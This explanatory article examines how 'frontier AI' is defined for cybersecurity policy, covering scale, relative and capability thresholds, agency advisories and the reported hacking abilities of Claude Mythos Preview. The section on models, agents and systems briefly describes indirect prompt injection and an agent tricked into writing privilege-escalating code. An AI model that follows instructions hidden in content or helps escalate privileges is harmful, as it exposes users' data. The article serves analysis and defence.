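# What "frontier AI" means in cybersecurity: definitions by scale, generality and capability

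## What is frontier AI, and why does cybersecurity need a definition of it?

Frontier AI is the most advanced general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time. Cybersecurity writers often describe it more technically, as large foundation models trained on internet-scale text and multimodal data, though their wording varies. *Engineering Risk-Aware, Security-by-Design Frameworks...* (Tallam, 2025), for instance, describes foundation models with "tens or hundreds of billions of parameters" trained on "internet-scale corpora ...". Nearly all the words in such descriptions are technical terms, some of which are vaguer than they look.

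### The parts of the description

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a picture, and produces an output. It learns from examples instead of following rules that programmers write by hand, and what it learns is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. During training, an algorithm checks the model's output against the examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce any error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

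"Large" usually refers to the number of parameters, which can mean either the total or the number active at a time. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion of them at a time (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*). In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model contains many smaller networks, and each piece of input passes through only a few. Mellum 2, a much smaller model of the same kind, has 12 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active (Pavlichenko, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*). Kimi K2 is therefore about 83 times as large as Mellum 2 by total parameters and about 13 times as large by active parameters.

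Developers measure training data in tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, such as a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Images can be cut into small patches in a similar way. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, equivalent to more than a hundred million novels at roughly 130,000 tokens each.

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford coined the term in 2021, partly because "large language model" was too narrow for models that also handle images or sound. A hospital could train a foundation model further on X-ray images, and a bank could turn the same model into a customer service assistant. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A model's generality is its ability to do many kinds of task without anyone building it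 for each one.

"Internet-scale" training data has no exact size. Developers gather it from a large share of the public web and filter out duplicates and harmful material, which usually leaves trillions of tokens. Small models reach this scale too. Mellum 2 trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, roughly two thirds as many as Kimi K2. Its training began with varied web data and shifted towards more code and mathematics.

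Multimodal models can take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images and audio. Some developers add vision to a finished language model. Others mix the kinds of data during the main training run. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, describes continuing to train Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data.

### What happens after the data

All of this mainly describes pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since each token passes through the active parameters, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens times the number of active parameters. By this estimate, pre-training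 Kimi K2 took nearly 19 times as much compute as pre-training Mellum 2, with only about one and a half times as much data.

Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm rewards good results. Post-training used to be a finishing step, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, although larger pre-training runs still help.

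An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so it can carry out multi-step tasks. Writers disagree about whether frontier AI includes agents. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) includes them. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, treats products such as OpenAI Codex as systems built on top of models, and points out that rules written for models will not cover them. The distinction is important in security because breaking into a network is a multi-step task.

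Anyone can download the weights (trained parameters) of an open-weight model. Once people have copies, the developer can no longer choose who uses the model or take it back. One of the largest open-weight models is Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Software flaws and Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. An exploit is a program or method that uses such a flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that finding a vulnerability and exploiting it take different skills, and that an attacker needs both. After finding a vulnerability, the attacker still has to work out, for example, exactly which inputs will corrupt the computer's memory in a useful way. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days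 to fix it.

These terms became central to the discussion of frontier AI on 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as a "general-purpose, unreleased frontier model". In a few weeks of testing, it had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

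One of the vulnerabilities had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how it worked. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches of data have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but never checked the start, and this missing check was the vulnerability. The exploit was a message with a start number about 2 billion away from any real one. That number made the computer's arithmetic overflow, so the code treated it as lying both before a gap in the data and after everything received so far. The code then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed the machine.

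Many vulnerabilities never become working attacks. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The larger change was in how often the model could turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws, but when given known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Evaluators outside Anthropic also found improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model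 a major advance in writing exploits.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train its model for hacking, and that these skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is one reason people in security care about the most advanced general models, and not only about tools made for their own field.

The company did not put the model on general sale. It first gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was meant to let defenders fix their systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was extending access to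 roughly 150 more organisations. In October it replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### What depends on the definition

Some consequences of the definition are legal. Sexton summarises the main laws passed by May 2026. The European Union requires developers to publish technical documentation and summaries of their training data, and adds cybersecurity and reporting duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". California's law requires developers to report incidents and publish assessments of their models' risks, and New York's will require much the same from January 2027. A developer whose model falls just outside the legal definition avoids these duties, however good the model is at finding flaws. A definition that is too broad imposes the same duties on developers whose models add little to what attackers can already do.

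Early access to a model also depends on the definition. A private company decided that its own model, Mythos Preview, was too capable for general release, and chose who could use it first. Organisations in that first group were already repairing their code while others, such as a hospital or a water company outside it, had to wait. Governments also want early access, and an American executive order of June 2026 provides for it on a voluntary basis for models that officials designate as "covered frontier models".

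Security teams also use "frontier AI" in planning, often as shorthand for what they assume attackers' tools can do, since they cannot prepare for every possible attacker. But these abilities spread, and in June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By then such a model might no longer be among the most advanced, but it would still be able to find the same flaws, and a team that watched only the newest models would miss it. The team's most urgent work may in any case be checking, disclosing and repairing flaws, because these steps, rather than finding flaws, are now the bottleneck.

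Common usage does not settle which models count as frontier AI. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses one umbrella term for general-purpose, foundation and frontier models for most purposes, which is reasonable in guidance meant for all of their developers but doesn't help distinguish the models. Bengio and colleagues describe frontier AI only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". When Sexton named seven frontier models in mid-May 2026, he included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but, surprisingly, not Mythos Preview, which the company had announced five weeks earlier. He did mention that developers were restricting access to their latest models because of the models' skill at hacking.

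### Three ways of drawing the line

Most definitions of frontier AI rely on one of three tests, and some combine them.

A scale definition classifies models by their amount of training data, number of parameters or training compute. The European Union's AI Act uses one, setting a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for closer scrutiny.

A relative definition compares a model with the best models of the day, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Sexton, for example, defines frontier models as "the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time".

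A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, for example in finding and exploiting software flaws, at which a model falls under a rule. The American designation "covered frontier model" works this way. It depends on a classified benchmarking process, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

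## Where did the term come from, and why does its meaning move?

"Frontier" was an ordinary adjective for new technology decades before anyone used it to classify AI models. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, cites a 1955 example about guided missiles from the Oxford English Dictionary. The phrase "frontier AI" begins to appear in the news archive Nexis around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported a minister's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". The phrase then meant little more than advanced research, and no one had to decide which models it covered.

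By the summer of 2023 people did have to decide, because researchers and companies had begun to propose rules for the most advanced models.

### The founding definitions of 2023 and 2024

The main early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 6 July 2023), applied the term to highly capable foundation models which "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, and "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities", so hacking was part of the policy term from the start. The definition excluded narrow AI, even when dangerous, such as a drug-discovery program that proposes toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such a program better.

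The word "could" matters because the authors believed that no deployed model yet had such capabilities, so a definition that required proof of danger would have covered nothing. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify, and to look for it among models that advanced the state of the art or used a very large amount of training compute. In practice, their test of danger relied on a comparison with the best existing models. Some of the authors wanted to make that comparison the definition, because regulators could then tell which projects a rule covered without first judging how dangerous each one was. The authors conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a law.

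On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their joint announcement, published on Google's blog as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing ..." and can perform many kinds of task. This definition relies on comparison with existing models and no longer mentions danger. Read literally, it excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced existing models. Yet the Forum opened its membership only to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models. The founders presumably meant models that exceed their predecessors' capabilities at launch.

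The British government used three definitions in about three months. In April 2023 it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and by September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce. As Making Science Public recounts, the September announcement defined the term by dangerous capabilities, much as Anderljung and colleagues had. In October the government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the coming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper defined the term as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The words "match or" included the best existing models, which the Forum's wording had excluded. The paper named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. An annex, *Future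 risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, noted that as of October 2023 the definition mainly covered very large neural networks of one design, the transformer.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) kept the comparison with today's best models but also included narrow AI that "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The 28 countries and the European Union that endorsed it therefore accepted a broader meaning than the one in the earlier discussion paper for the same summit. The declaration also named cybersecurity as an area of particular concern.

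At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their definition of frontier AI, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), follows the British discussion paper with two small changes. It covers "models or systems", which brings in products built around a model, such as an agent with tools. It also omits the word "today's". In a paper from October 2023, "today's most advanced models" could mean the models of that month. On that reading the threshold is fixed, and almost every leading model since then will always count as frontier AI. Without the word, the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time someone applies the definition.

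In the Seoul text, each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. By December 2025, four more companies had joined, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), from the research group METR, listed twelve companies with published safety policies.

These texts are no longer current. Governments wrote theirs for particular meetings, and the Forum has since replaced its wording. People still define the term by comparison with the best models.

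### How a relative definition works

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist's summary of workshops held in 2023, describes two uses of "frontier AI". Some people meant models at or beyond the cutting edge, which moves as the field advances. Others meant any model above a certain level of risk. If that level is fixed, more models pass it as they improve, eventually including models far behind the best. Toner and Fist found this an odd use of "frontier", but they saw its appeal, since risk is the reason for regulating.

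Applying a relative definition means ranking the models that exist on a given date and seeing which are at the top. A model can therefore gain or lose frontier status without changing.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is an example. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a US House subcommittee, lists it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the leading frontier models of late spring 2025. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had used the two models to find 15 zero-days in open-source software. When Meserole testified on 4 June 2026, his examples of the latest frontier models were Mythos and GPT-5.5. A copy of GPT-4.1 run that day would have had the same parameters as before and could still have found the same kinds of flaw in the same code. But it would no longer have matched the most advanced models, so it would have stopped being frontier AI under the Seoul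 wording.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, show how far the frontier had moved. The best models scored roughly 60% at the beginning of 2025 and around 80% a year later. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported 93% for Mythos, which put a model scoring 60% 33 points behind.

### Adding a time window

If only the best models count, the group is tiny and can change with every release. Toner and Fist called this a "thin" frontier and contrasted it with a "thicker" one that also moves but includes some models behind the leaders. They did not say how thick it should be, but two later definitions set the thickness at a year.

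The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately set the threshold below the best current models so that more organisations could contribute to its work. The low threshold does little harm because the Forum uses it only to decide membership. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a firm that wants to join must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

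In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) put the term to a more demanding use. They want independent auditors to inspect leading AI companies, with access to confidential information. They count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its scores across a wide range of general benchmarks are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". They prefer to measure capabilities rather than inputs such as computing power or spending, because capabilities are more directly connected to risk. At least four of them, including Anderljung and Brundage, also worked on the 2023 paper that had linked the term to danger.

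Both definitions come close to a single rule. Let B(t) be the best score that any model had reached by date t. A model with score s then counts as frontier on date t if

s ≥ B(t − 12 months).

(The Forum requires a strictly higher score.) Suppose a model takes the lead in March 2025 and a better one goes on general sale in September 2025. The March model stays on the frontier until September 2026, when the better model has been out for a year. Models from developers who follow the leaders have less time on the frontier. For example, a new model that only equals what the best could do eight months before its launch will be a frontier model for four months.

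Brundage and colleagues regard their inclusion of systems as the main difference from the Forum's definition, but two others look at least as important for cybersecurity. One is that the Forum compares a model only with widely deployed ones. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so under the Forum's wording that release did not start the twelve-month clock for any weaker model. The auditing definition's "state-of-the-art" has no such condition, so the clock could start with a restricted release, or even with a model that no outsider has seen.

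The definitions also differ in what counts as good performance. The Forum accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities, so a general-purpose model with middling overall scores but exceptional hacking ability could qualify under its definition but not under the auditing one. Brundage and colleagues admit this weakness, noting that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still do badly on general benchmarks. They suggest that auditors could add separate thresholds for particular risks.

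### Strengths and weaknesses of a moving line

A relative definition is convenient because nobody has to update it. The Seoul wording applied to the models of May 2024 and applies equally well to Mythos Preview. But a fixed threshold for training compute becomes outdated as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

But whoever measures which models are best still has to do the updating, and that work is getting harder. Meserole reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking benchmark, and that many public cyber benchmarks are close to the point where their scores no longer distinguish between models. If several models from a year ago score 100% on a test, a new model cannot outscore them on it, however much better it is.

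Under a relative definition, a developer also cannot know in advance whether its model will count. That depends on how well the model turns out, which is difficult to predict, and on what competitors release in the meantime, which is even harder. Anderljung and colleagues thought it essential that a legal definition let developers know in advance, since some rules would apply to development itself and a company needs to know about those before it starts training. A one-year window helps the leading companies, who can be fairly sure of falling within it, but does much less for a developer whose models usually arrive ten or eleven months behind. Brundage and colleagues accept that inputs such as computing power, revenue and spending are imperfect measures of capability but more predictable for companies, and they think this helps explain why regulators use them more often. As a compromise,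 the 2023 paper suggested counting any model trained with more compute than those already deployed. A developer knows its own compute before training, but it would have to find out how much others had used.

For security, the most serious weakness is that a dangerous model can drop out of the definition while remaining just as dangerous.

A relative definition drops an old model when a better one arrives, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaws the old model can find. In its defence, Anderljung and colleagues, who called frontier AI "a dynamic category", expected that a model might stop qualifying as society's defences improved. An old model is less of a threat if software makers have repaired every flaw it can find. That may be the case for a well-maintained web browser, but it is a poor description of the small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government that Meserole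 worries about, which have thin defences and outdated protocols.

Anderljung and colleagues also considered a comparison that avoids this problem. The rules would apply to any model expected to perform better than the most capable models that testing had shown to lack dangerous capabilities. This threshold moves too, but it rises only when testers clear a stronger model, so a dangerous model cannot fall below it just because its competitors have improved. However, it is hard to predict which models will perform better, because a model that used more compute and data can still be weaker than one with a more efficient algorithm or a better dataset. To tell which differences matter, regulators would need information that companies regard as highly sensitive.

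Toner and Fist nonetheless judged the cutting-edge definition the most feasible basis for regulation. They mainly wanted governments to see where the technology was heading, and new abilities tend to appear first in the leading models. Older models drop out of this definition, which does little harm to that purpose because officials have already had a chance to study them. But the omission is a serious problem in a rule meant to keep hacking tools away from attackers.

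The number of models that a time window includes also depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown in general capability scores would leave very few systems in scope, and that faster progress would have the opposite effect. For example, the best SWE-bench scores rose by about 20 points in the year to early 2026, so a one-year window on that benchmark included models up to about 20 points behind the leaders. If the best scores had risen by only 5 points, a model 15 points behind would have been outside the window.

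That argument assumes, however, that the followers stay equally far behind. If they keep improving while the leaders stall, they will catch up, and there will be more frontier models after the slowdown than before it. Either way, the number of frontier models depends on how far apart the developers are, and it could double or halve without any change in the number of models that can break into a hospital's network.

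### Objections to the word itself

Some critics object to the word "frontier" however it is defined. Helfrich's 2024 article in *AI and Ethics* is titled *The harms of terminology: why we should reject so-called "frontier AI"*.

One reason to be suspicious of the term is that "frontier" is flattering. The Oxford English Dictionary includes "pioneering, innovative" in its definition, and Making Science Public connects the word with American stories of the Wild West and *Star Trek*'s final frontier. A company that calls its new product a frontier model is both classifying and advertising it. Even the association with danger can help sales, since a model that might threaten public safety must be powerful.

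Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the Bletchley summit, wrote in October 2023 that the British government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary".

He was wrong about the coinage, since the phrase was in print by 2018, but he had a better case on influence. The July 2023 paper had 24 authors. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation and others worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although most came from universities, think tanks and other organisations. Less than three weeks later, four companies used "frontier" in the name of their own industry body. The paper also warned that rules which draw on private-sector expertise may be biased towards industry.

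The charge that the risks are imaginary has become hard to defend in cybersecurity. Meserole, who admittedly runs the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents throughout their attacks, from reconnaissance to the theft of data. Less skilled criminals were making and selling AI-generated ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. These attacks don't settle the separate worry that talk of frontier AI crowds out other subjects. Before the summit, Stilgoe and others held a separate event on matters such as policing, workers' rights and the climate, where much older and simpler systems can also do harm.

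Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, gave the government's reply in the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. He said the summit had focused on frontier AI "very deliberately as these are the models which are most capable", and that more capable systems can bring more risk. This is a good reason to hold a meeting about the most capable models, but not to call them "frontier" models, since the argument doesn't depend on the name. Barrett and colleagues use their umbrella term and largely do without the word "frontier".

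The better defence of the word is that people need a short name for a group whose members keep changing. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "frontier AI" "very helpful" for the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns against governing only those models. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, treats the dispute as important because the choice of terms can affect policy agendas and how well laws can be enforced. It predicts that arguments over such terms will grow and says they should.

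Promotional use of "frontier" is most of a problem when a company gives no test for the word, because readers then have no way to dispute it. By contrast, a competitor with a set of benchmarks can check the claim that a model is "better than every model widely deployed for at least 12 months."

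## What do security agencies and security researchers mean by it?

In the four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, security agencies in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and several other countries published advice on frontier AI. They wrote for company directors and network defenders, who mainly wanted to know what to do. Few agencies explained how to tell whether a given model counts as frontier AI. Researchers have been more explicit, but they disagree about whether the term covers only models or also the software around them.

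### What the agencies write

The fullest agency definition predates Mythos and comes from the glossary of *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025. The glossary defines frontier AI as systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced systems". (Read literally, the entry has the tasks matching the capabilities, which can't be what the agency meant.) This is almost the same as the British government's definition of October 2023, with "systems" in place of "models".

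In the same glossary, an AI system includes the host infrastructure, the access controls and the programming interface, and it can contain several models. Taken literally, this definition makes the servers that run a frontier model part of frontier AI. That suits an agency that has to think about attackers breaking into the servers, though it would be an odd way to describe what a model can do.

Elsewhere, the usual definition is some version of "most advanced". New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), calls frontier AI "the most advanced models of AI software". The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026) describes it as "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026),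 uses "the most recent advanced AI models available", and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* uses "the most recent, capable and advanced models available".

These definitions are relative, but none includes a rule for how close to the best a model must be. "Recent" is also a problem, because a small model released last week is more recent than Mythos Preview but far less capable. The Canadian agency's example of frontier AI is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations, so "available" presumably includes models with restricted access.

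Agencies usually mention the ability to find vulnerabilities in the sentence after the definition. NCSC-NZ adds that frontier models "have demonstrated the ability to discover vulnerabilities in software products", and CSA Singapore lists abilities such as analysing large codebases, detecting subtle logic flaws and suggesting patches. These statements describe what leading models have done and are not part of the definition, since neither agency states how well a model must do these things to qualify. In April, NCSC-NZ also applied the term to models that could find flaws but, unlike Mythos Preview, did not automatically turn them into working exploits, which was the ability that had alarmed people most. By June the agency had published a second guide, *Frontier AI: Managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* (2026), which kept the definition and left out Mythos.

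The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), describes frontier models by their effect, which is to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. This description is useful as a warning, but as a definition it would exclude a model that had no such effect because its developer kept it in a laboratory, however good the model was at hacking.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Australia's main cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), cited it as an example of what frontier AI could mean for security. ASD wrote that each generation of frontier models was better at "reading, reasoning about and manipulating code", but it did not define "frontier AI".

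A definition came later, through the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). In May, its article *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarised ASD's first two updates. The article added that developers train frontier models on "massive datasets", which neither update mentions, and gave GPT-4 as an example of the most advanced systems "currently available", although GPT-4 had been released three years earlier. In August, ASD and AICD (2026) published joint guidance for boards, which describes frontier models as typically having advanced reasoning, software development, language or multimodal abilities, and as "trained at scale using state-of-the-art techniques".

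The ASD and AICD wording comes closest of any agency's to a definition by scale, though it gives no figure. Its threshold also hardly changes over time. ASD and AICD write that frontier models have been widely available since early 2023, and they compare them with "conventional automated tools" instead of with each other. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped counting as a frontier model within about a year under the Seoul wording, but it would still count here, because a better model's arrival does not change how GPT-4.1 compares with an ordinary vulnerability scanner. The Canadian and Australian pages would give readers quite different lists of frontier models.

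### The Five Eyes statement

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence as the Five Eyes. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six of their cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page call to business leaders that uses the phrase "frontier AI" twice without defining it. The signatories thought frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

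They did not say which ability would arrive within months, so it will be hard to judge later whether they were right. Britain's NCSC made a forecast that is easier to check in 2025, when it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. ASD reported that by the end of April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had seen Claude Mythos complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in some of its runs. The simulated network had no active defenders or alerting, and the model often got stuck where the testers had divided the network into segments, so this result does not quite disprove the forecast.

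The lack of a definition does little harm to the advice. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies want leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. They admit that none of this is new. A water company, for example, should patch its software whether the attacker is using Mythos or a year-old model that anyone can download.

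The vagueness matters more when an agency makes a claim about who has the technology. In its 30 April update, ASD wrote that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's techniques for discovering vulnerabilities with inexpensive open-weight models. It concluded that defenders could no longer safely assume attackers would be many months behind the frontier. If frontier AI means the most advanced models, those inexpensive models are not frontier AI, even though they could do part of what had led the agencies to write about the subject. They could do only part of it because reproducing some discovery techniques is a smaller achievement than combining separate hacking tasks into a whole intrusion, which had set Mythos apart in the British tests.

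### Model, agent or system?

All of these agencies except the British one define frontier AI as a kind of model. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, by Wenbo Guo, Yujin Potter and colleagues, notes that others have used the term only for foundation models and widens it to "broader advanced AI systems", including agents. It uses "agent" to mean a hybrid system that combines a foundation model with conventional software, such as a database or a code interpreter. It doesn't say how advanced a system has to be to count as frontier AI.

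Security researchers have good reason to count the software around a model as well as the model itself. A model on its own only produces output, so an attacker needs another program to run the scans, return the results to the model and send the exploit. Guo and colleagues describe a common design in which one agent plans the work and divides it into tasks, which specialised agents carry out with conventional tools. Systems that combined AI with other software found and repaired real zero-days in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. A test of the bare model could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker would get from it. Guo and colleagues want hacking benchmarks to let models call tools and to compare different agent designs.

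The other reason is that connecting a model to software creates new weaknesses. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions about an organisation's data. A model writes code, a Python interpreter runs it, a web server handles the requests, and a database holds records that only some users may see. An attacker words a question so that the model writes code that raises the attacker's privileges. The interpreter runs this code like any other, and the attacker can then read records they were not allowed to see.

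Testing the parts separately could easily miss this. The model only writes code, which is harmless until something runs it, and the interpreter runs code as designed. The flaw is that the system passes code from the model to the interpreter without a check, so testers have to examine the whole system to find it. Attacks can also come through the model's input. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them when the agent reads it.

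Guo and colleagues reviewed the defences in 2025 and found that most protected only the model, and none offered a mathematical guarantee for a hybrid system. One difficulty is that proving a program correct requires an exact statement of what it should do. Engineers can often write such a statement for conventional software, but nobody knows how to write one for most of what a neural network does.

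ASD has since come close to the researchers' view. In a mid-2026 update, it discusses harnesses, the software around one or more models that plans tasks, calls tools, checks results and coordinates agents. ASD writes that "the engineered system, not the model alone" delivers capability, and that a good harness running mid-tier models can achieve results comparable to the top frontier models'. One of its examples is Microsoft's MDASH, which directs more than 100 specialised agents across several models to find flaws, debate them and prove they are exploitable. MDASH helped Microsoft's researchers find flaws in Windows. The company's June 2026 update contained a record 206 patches, although ASD does not say how many came from MDASH.

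If ASD is right, a ranking of models is a poor guide to where the strongest attacks will come from. A mid-tier model in an excellent harness is not frontier AI under any definition that says "most advanced models", including those used in Australia. ASD gives little evidence for "comparable", though. It refers to results on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, without giving scores, and it consulted Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which make harnesses on its list. Its weaker claim, that the harness can matter as much as the model, is easier to accept, since a model without tools cannot carry out an intrusion.

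Systems, the wider unit, are harder to list than models. A model has a name, a developer and a fixed set of parameters, but a new system is created whenever somebody connects a model to a harness. ASD's list includes OpenHack, an open-source project that packages vulnerability research to run inside widely available coding tools. A model's developer cannot know how many systems use the model or how good the best of them is.

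Systems are also hard to measure. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark, tests what it calls "frontier AI systems" on realistic simulated networks. The systems exploited real web vulnerabilities and made progress through internal networks like those of a large company. They also missed hidden parts of the target and struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and their results varied widely between runs. A definition of "frontier" based on a minimum score would have to specify how many attempts each system gets and whether the best or the average counts. An attacker who can easily try again would care most about the best attempt.

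So far the agencies have mostly handled this by treating agentic AI and frontier AI as separate subjects. On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency and its Five Eyes partners released joint guidance on adopting agentic AI (CISA, 2026). That guidance is for organisations that want to use agents, while the frontier AI pages are largely about what attackers might do with models. This separation stops working when an attacker uses an agent. NCSC-NZ avoids the problem by calling Mythos Preview an "agentic model", but that term attributes to the model something that depends partly on the tools around it.

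### Can a specialised model count?

The original policy definitions mostly covered general-purpose models, and some security researchers have kept that restriction. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) contrasts frontier language models with "vertical foundation models", its term for models trained on security data for professional use. The study tested eight general models on five applications. With access to the source code, the models reported many flaws that did not exist. When they could only probe the running application, they found few of the flaws without a testing method to follow. Agents that followed such a method found more than half, but still needed a conventional program to filter out false reports. The paper concludes that the way forward is to build specialised models.

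Their own results support better harnesses at least as well, because the method and the checking program made the difference, and neither involved training a new model. The term "frontier LLMs" in the title is also broader than the test. The researchers tried to include Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8 but met repeated refusals on grounds of cybersecurity risk, so they did not test the model that had prompted most of the agencies' advice.

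*Hephaestus* (2026), a proposal for an AI system that would do cybersecurity research, distinguishes between frontier models with strong hacking abilities, specialised security models, and working AI security systems. Its example of the first is Mythos Preview, and its example of the second is a security model based on Llama 3.1, an older general model from Meta. This usage is tidier than that of Guo and colleagues and reserves "frontier" for general models, but it stays tidy only if the strongest hacking ability remains in general models.

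In its assessment, NCSC expected AI to improve the discovery and exploitation of zero-days most for skilled attackers who could fine-tune models or build their own systems "dedicated to vulnerability exploitation". A system that a government built only for that purpose would not perform a wide variety of tasks, so it would fall outside the definition of frontier AI in the assessment's glossary. NCSC does warn about such systems under another name, "AI-enabled cyber tools", but anyone who used its definition of frontier AI to decide which AI to watch would overlook one of the threats the agency took most seriously.

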